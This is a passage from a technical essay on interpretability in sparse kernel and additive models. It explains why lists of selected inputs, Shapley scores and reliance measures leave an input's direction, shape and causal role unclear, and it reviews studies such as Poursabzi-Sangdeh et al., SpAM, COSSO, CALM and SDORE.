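$$f(x)=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=2x-4x^3.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ average zero and equal 0.5 at $x=0.5$. With a single input, the score must be the prediction minus its average, so it is 0.5 for both functions. But at that point $f$ has slope 1 and $g$ has slope $-1$, so the score doesn't help someone decide whether to raise or lower the input. Kernel models have the same problem, because both functions belong to the space of a cubic polynomial kernel with a positive constant. A tight limit on the RKHS norm would rule out some of the more extreme cases, but it is unclear how much of the theorem would still hold.

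Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out how the model's output changes when an input rises by 0.1, one can raise that input by 0.1 and compare the outputs.

A list of selected inputs is not an attribution of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The list does determine how the model responds to dropped inputs, because changing them never changes the output. A Shapley value of zero doesn't guarantee this. For example, $f(x)=x$ has a Shapley value of zero at $x=0$, although its slope there is 1. But the list determines the model's response to kept inputs no better than the scores do, because $f$ and $g$ have the same list as well as the same scores.

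### What built-in sparsity avoids

Exact sparsity thus avoids the problems that come from explaining a model from outside. An explanation can't mistakenly credit a dropped input, and the choice of background data can't change which inputs were dropped. Problems that come from the data remain, because proxies, suppressors and equally accurate alternatives affect a sparse predictor as much as any other. Haufe and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that supposedly interpretable models share these limits with explanations computed after training.

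They do grant that sparse models leave fewer inputs to investigate. This is a considerable practical advantage. Four inputs have only 16 subsets, so exact Shapley values are easy to compute under any rule. An analyst can also plot the output against each pair of inputs and ask an expert about the role of each input. With 40 inputs there are 780 pairs, and few people would look at them all.

### Why selection does not establish causes

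In the suppressor example, the barometer reading has two causes, pressure and warmth. Among days with the same reading, it rains less on those when the hall is warmer, because more of the reading comes from warmth. The negative weight on the thermometer in the predictor $x_1-x_2$ correctly accounts for this. Someone who took that weight as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that heating the hall prevents rain.

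The mistake is just as easy to make with less absurd inputs. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a medical condition that causes a symptom. The symptom is an excellent input for a diagnostic model, but treating it changes the model's output without curing the condition.

Fisher and colleagues work out what it would take for reliance to have a causal meaning. Let the input be a treatment that each patient either gets or doesn't, and let the predictor be the true average outcome given the treatment and the patient's other characteristics. They need two assumptions. Among patients with the same characteristics, who gets treated must be unrelated to how each patient would fare with or without treatment, and every type of patient must have some chance of either. If the treatment changes every patient's outcome by the same amount $\tau$, their result simplifies to

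$$\mathrm{MR}=1+\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,\tau^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of patients who get the treatment and $\sigma^2$ is the variance in outcomes that the treatment and characteristics leave unexplained.

Even under ideal assumptions, reliance mixes the size of an effect with how common the treatment is, and it leaves out the direction. With $\tau=2$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the reliance is 3 when half of the patients get the treatment and 1.08 when 1% do. If everyone gets it, the reliance is 1, and no selection method could pick the treatment, however effective, because the input never varies. Because the effect is squared, a helpful treatment and an equally harmful one have the same reliance.

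A selection algorithm tests neither assumption. If doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the data don't record how sick they were, the drug will predict bad outcomes, and the algorithm may well select it even if the drug does nothing. To learn whether the drug has an effect, someone would have to find out how the doctors chose which patients to treat, or assign the drug at random.

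## What a list of inputs leaves unexplained

Even when the question isn't about causes, someone with a faithful list of the selected inputs may be unable to say what the predictor will do. The table shows four predictors of two inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Predictor | At (1, 1) | At (1, −1) | At (−1, −1) | Effect of raising $x_2$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 2 | 0 | −2 | Raises the prediction |
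| $x_1-x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | Lowers it |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | Raises it if $x_1$ is positive, lowers it if $x_1$ is negative |
| $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | Raises it if $x_2$ is positive, lowers it if $x_2$ is negative |

The predictors $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$, $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ and $x_1x_2$ all depend on both inputs, and every derivative norm is 1, so a report of the selected inputs and their norms would be the same for each. Yet $x_1+x_2$ increases with $x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ decreases with it, and $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ has a different shape from both. With $x_1x_2$, increasing $x_2$ raises the prediction when $x_1$ is positive and lowers it when $x_1$ is negative. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 with a positive constant can express all four. Separate lists for different parts of the data, as in xRFM, show which inputs matter in each part, but they still don't show the direction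 or shape of an input's effect, or whether it depends on the other inputs.

Even a list with one input can leave a lot open. The weather model refitted on the barometer alone has the formula

$$f(b) = -0.72\,e^{-b^2} + 2.16\,e^{-(b-1)^2},$$

where $b$ is the barometer's fall. It gives these forecasts:

| Barometer fall | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rain (mm) | −0.23 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 1.89 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

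The model predicts less than half as much rain when the barometer falls by 2 as when it falls by 1, and a negative amount when it rises. The training days cover only falls of 0 and 1, and an input's similarity to every training day fades to zero far from those values. Someone who knows only that the forecast depends on the barometer would probably expect more rain after a larger fall.

The formula is short only because there are three training days, two of them with the same reading.

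### Whether few inputs make a model transparent

In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) present kernel methods with sparsity as intrinsically interpretable. They argue that sparsity makes it easier for a person to follow how the model reaches its predictions. One of their examples is a model that bases its predictions mainly on two gene pathways. Knowing which pathways the model uses would help a biologist decide what to study next, but it doesn't show whether activity in the first pathway raises or lowers a patient's risk, or whether it matters only when the second pathway is active.

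Lipton accepts that a sparse linear model is easier to simulate by hand than a dense one, but denies that any type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A large decision tree may need only a short path from root to leaf, whereas a kernel predictor generally adds up all its terms for each prediction.

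In his flu example, a linear model might associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Dropping one input during variable selection can therefore reverse the direction of another input's effect, and the list of kept inputs would not show the reversal.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a better reason to value short lists. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so a model with few inputs gives them a chance to see how the inputs work together. She calls a model fully transparent when people understand how all its variables relate to one another, and a list alone doesn't provide that understanding. She makes a similar point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neural network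 relies on. In her example, one photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so the maps don't explain why the network would choose either label.

Shorter lists of inputs also mean fewer forms with typing errors, a benefit that requires no understanding of the model. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, needs more than 130 factors, and that if people mistype 1% of them, over half of the forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with 4% for a form with four inputs.

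Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that sparsity is often one component of interpretability, but that people who build models generally wouldn't equate the two. An earlier review, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), notes that sparsity can leave few enough variables for a person to study their interactions in a heatmap. On both accounts, variable selection makes a model easier to examine but doesn't replace examining it.

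### What people could do with a two-input model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people that tested these ideas. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost everyone saw the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

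The two-input model was simple enough to use by hand. It added \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted \$260,000.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than people who saw none.

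The condition with two inputs and hidden coefficients is the closest to having a list of selected inputs without the formula. The published test statistics imply that going from eight inputs to two reduced the error in people's guesses of the model's output about four times as much when the coefficients were visible as when they were hidden. In the second experiment the ratio was about seven, and the improvement with hidden coefficients could have been due to chance. A short list therefore helped people anticipate the model's output mainly when they could also see how it used the inputs. Even with only two inputs, a kernel predictor has no fixed price per bathroom that people could be shown.

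Being able to anticipate the model did not improve people's decisions. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. Those who saw the simple, visible model followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-input model with hidden coefficients, although in the first experiment they rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

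The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at about \$1.5 million because it weighted bathrooms heavily.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to typical US levels | Harmful |
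| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before learning about the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Their fourth experiment supports this, because the warning removed the difference. That experiment used only two-input models, so two visible coefficients were enough to cause the problem.

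These results come from members of the public using one linear model for one task. The participants also saw all eight facts about each apartment, so a model that used only two may have seemed too crude to trust. Doctors or engineers working with a familiar model might behave differently. Visible coefficients did help the researchers, who used the large one for bathrooms to work out which apartments the model would overprice.

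### Models made of curves

An additive model shows the direction and shape of each effect by giving every input its own curve, $f(x)=\sum_a f_a(x_a)$. Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues (2007), in *Sparse Additive Models*, introduced SpAM, which penalises the size of each curve:

$$\sum_{a=1}^{d}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[f_a(X_a)^2\right]}.$$

The SpAM penalty resembles the one in DENOVAS, but it measures the heights of the curves instead of their slopes. In the earlier example $x_1+0.1\sin(50x_2)$, the derivative norms were 1 and 3.5, which made the small sine term look more important than $x_1$. The SpAM penalties are 1.81 and 0.07, which rank the inputs in the same order as their shares of the variance.

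SpAM fits one input's curve at a time by smoothing whatever the other curves have not explained. It then scales that curve down, to zero if it is small enough, much as NVSD scales down a block of slopes. In one example with 150 data points and 200 inputs, the outcome was the sum of a sine wave, a parabola, a straight line and an exponential curve, plus noise. A person can recognise these shapes in a plot but not from a list of four input names. Ravikumar and colleagues also prove that SpAM recovers exactly the right inputs in the limit of large samples, even when the inputs far outnumber the data points. This is a stronger result than the screening guarantee for DENOVAS, but the proof assumes that the true function is additive.

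That assumption rules out interactions. If two independent inputs have mean zero and the outcome is $x_1x_2$, the best additive predictor is zero everywhere, so keeping either input would not improve SpAM's predictions.

Lin and Zhang (2006), in *Component selection and smoothing in multivariate nonparametric regression*, allow interactions by writing the function as

$$f(x)=b+\sum_a f_a(x_a)+\sum_{a<c}f_{ac}(x_a,x_c)+\cdots$$

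COSSO penalises the sum of the components' RKHS norms, so it can remove a curve or a whole pairwise surface. The COSSO paper notes that users typically stop at low-order interactions so that they can understand and plot the result. Selecting inputs first makes this much more practical, since four inputs have only four possible curves and six pairwise surfaces.

Each COSSO component is still a sum over the training points. This matters less than it does for the whole predictor, because readers can see the component's curve in a plot without following the arithmetic. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* likewise counts additive models as decomposable even when their calculations are complicated. So a large number of training points makes a kernel model seriously harder to understand mainly when the function has too many inputs to plot.

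Surfaces can be hard to read, and they miss interactions among three inputs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents CALM, which gives an input several curves and chooses between them using simple conditions on the other inputs. In a model of bicycle rentals, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on working days but subtracts 122 on days off. The table shows the share of variance that three kinds of model explained on simulated data.

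| How the effect of $x_3$ varies | One curve per input | Curves and pairwise surfaces | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches with the sign of $x_2$ | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Switches with the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| Changes smoothly with $x_2$ | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

The first two rows suit CALM because the true effects switch abruptly. A model with pairwise surfaces was more accurate than CALM on eight of 14 real regression tasks and less accurate on one. CALM's predictions can also have jumps that its plots don't fully show. If temperature has separate curves for night and day, changing the hour can switch the temperature curve and make the prediction jump. The plot for the hour can mark where this happens but can't show the exact size of the jump.

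A user study with 25 people compared CALM's curves with a main curve and heatmaps for the same input. Participants answered 54% of questions correctly with CALM and 34% with the heatmaps. All participants saw the two displays in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference. The study compared ways of displaying interactions, not numbers of inputs, but it suggests that people can misread a model even when all the relevant information is on the screen.

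### Rewriting a kernel predictor as a linear formula

Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, take a fitted kernel model and look for ordinary coefficients on the original inputs. If $X$ is the table of training inputs and $\eta$ is the list of fitted values, they look for coefficients $\gamma$ with

$$\eta = X\gamma.$$

An exact solution exists when there are at least as many inputs as data points and $X$ has full rank, meaning no data point is a linear combination of the others. Groenen and Greenacre conclude that people can then interpret the coefficients as they would in ordinary regression.

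A linear formula that reproduces a kernel predictor's fitted values may not describe the predictor elsewhere, because the two are only guaranteed to agree at the training points. Suppose the predictor is $x_1x_2$ and the training points are $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The fitted values are 1 and 2, and the only linear formula that reproduces them is $0\cdot x_1+1\cdot x_2$, in which $x_1$ has no effect. But at the new point $(3,1)$, the kernel predictor gives 3 and the linear formula gives 1. When the training points are linearly independent, as they are here, a linear formula can match any list of fitted values, even random numbers, so an exact match is no evidence that the predictor is close to linear. Groenen and Greenacre acknowledge that the kernel's predictions for new data are not a linear combination of the inputs.

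Their first application predicts the sugar content of apples from 255 measurements of light. With 119 training apples, the kernel model and its linear version had identical training errors. On new apples the kernel model did better in about 62 of 100 random splits.

With fewer inputs than data points, the linear version only approximates the kernel model. The second application predicts Crohn's disease from 48 groups of bacteria, using 650 training samples. The kernel model misclassified 16.3% of new samples, its linear version 20.0% and ordinary logistic regression 20.6%. The linear version therefore kept only about a seventh of the kernel model's advantage over logistic regression, although it accounted for about 75% of the kernel matrix by the researchers' measure. The linear version's coefficients describe a model that behaves much more like logistic regression than like the kernel model.

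Variable selection makes an exact match less likely because it reduces the number of inputs but not the number of data points. A weather model with four inputs and 5,000 days of data would be far from meeting the conditions for an exact match.

### Plots and slopes for a selected model

A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one input changes:

$$\mathrm{PD}_a(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(t,\,x_{i,-a}).$$

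Here $x_{i,-a}$ holds the other inputs of training point $i$. For the refitted barometer model, this is the whole predictor, so the plot would show the drop in forecast rain after a fall of about 1.1.

With several inputs, the averaging can hide an effect completely. If both inputs have mean zero, the plots for $x_1x_2$ are flat, like those for an input the model ignores. The list of selected inputs is more informative here than the plot, because it shows that the input matters somewhere. Drawing a separate curve for each data point reveals that the lines slope in different directions, but 5,000 overlapping lines are hard to read. Like permutation importance, these plots can combine input values that never occur together.

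Slopes describe individual cases. For $x_1x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, so plotting that slope against $x_2$ reveals the interaction. The derivative norm loses this information because it squares and averages the slopes. Kernel predictors have a closed formula for their slopes, so reporting them for every prediction takes little computation.

A slope is reliable only for small changes. In the barometer model, the slope at a fall of 1 is 0.53 mm per unit. Extending a line with that slope to a fall of 2 gives 2.42 mm, about three times the model's forecast of 0.78 mm. For larger changes, the direct comparison that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is safer.

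### Inputs that mean nothing by themselves

These plots are useful only if people understand the inputs. Lipton requires this for decomposability, which excludes some models with heavily engineered or anonymous inputs. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. The pixel in row 40, column 12 may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so a curve for its brightness would have no stable meaning.

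Sparsity can also depend on the choice of coordinates. The earlier predictor that depended only on $x_1+x_2$ needs both inputs, but it would need only one after a 45-degree rotation of the data. Rotation doesn't change distances, so an ordinary Gaussian kernel gives no reason to prefer one description over the other. When the inputs are age and temperature, people prefer the original coordinates because they know what each one means. The internal activations of a neural network (the numbers it computes between its input and its output) don't come with known meanings. Their coordinates aren't completely arbitrary, since networks usually apply their nonlinear step to each activation separately, but that doesn't make each activation meaningful to a person.

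This limits deep kernel learning, which Bektaş and Gönen include among their interpretable methods. It transforms the data with a neural network and then applies a kernel to the result. A predictor that keeps only a few of the transformed features could still depend on every original measurement, as with the combinations in RegFeaL.

### What carries over to neural networks

The derivative norm can easily be used with other models, because it requires only a function with derivatives. In *Semi-Supervised Deep Sobolev Regression*, Ding, Duan and colleagues (2024) train neural networks with a penalty on the average squared gradient, then select inputs by the size of the derivative with respect to each one. Computing derivatives doesn't require outcomes, so their method, SDORE, can also apply the penalty at unlabelled data points. A kernel method could do the same, which would reduce the gaps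 between the points where the penalty controls the derivatives.

In one test, the outcome was the sum of all pairwise products of four inputs, and 16 other inputs were irrelevant. With 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled points, SDORE gave the four relevant inputs clearly larger derivatives than the rest. A network trained without the penalty also gave a large derivative to an irrelevant input.

The selection rule was less convincing because it kept inputs whose derivatives were above the 75% quantile. This selects five of the 20 inputs regardless of the data, so at least one of the selected inputs had to be irrelevant. For less clear cases, Ding and colleagues suggest adding inputs in order of importance until accuracy on separate data stops improving.

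As in kernel models, the squared penalty does not set derivatives to zero. Ding and colleagues still state that the set of inputs with nonzero derivatives equals the true set with probability approaching 1, and say this follows directly from the convergence of the derivatives. As with DENOVAS, convergence alone does not guarantee that the two sets match, but it supports selection with a suitable cut-off. They leave sparse and grouped penalties for neural networks to future work.

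Several guarantees for kernel methods don't apply to neural networks. There is no representer theorem that reduces the search to a known list of functions, and the training objective generally isn't convex, so two runs can end with different predictors and different selected inputs. There is also no RKHS norm to limit how much the prediction can change between the points where the slopes are small.

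Neural networks can also use input weights, which are often called gates. A gate of exactly zero removes the input, as long as the input doesn't also enter the network elsewhere. A small gate is much weaker evidence that the network ignores the input, because the next layer can compensate for it. A gate of 0.01 followed by a weight of 100 has the same effect as a gate of 1 followed by a weight of 1. In kernel ridge regression, compensating for a small input weight generally requires a function with a larger RKHS norm, which the objective penalises. A network needs a separate penalty on its later weights to discourage this.

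Bektaş and Gönen also mention research on binary masks, which switch a network's inputs or internal units on or off. They say such masks reveal only part of the model's logic, because the rest of the network may remain complex. If a mask leaves four inputs on, the network can still combine those four in any way its remaining layers allow.
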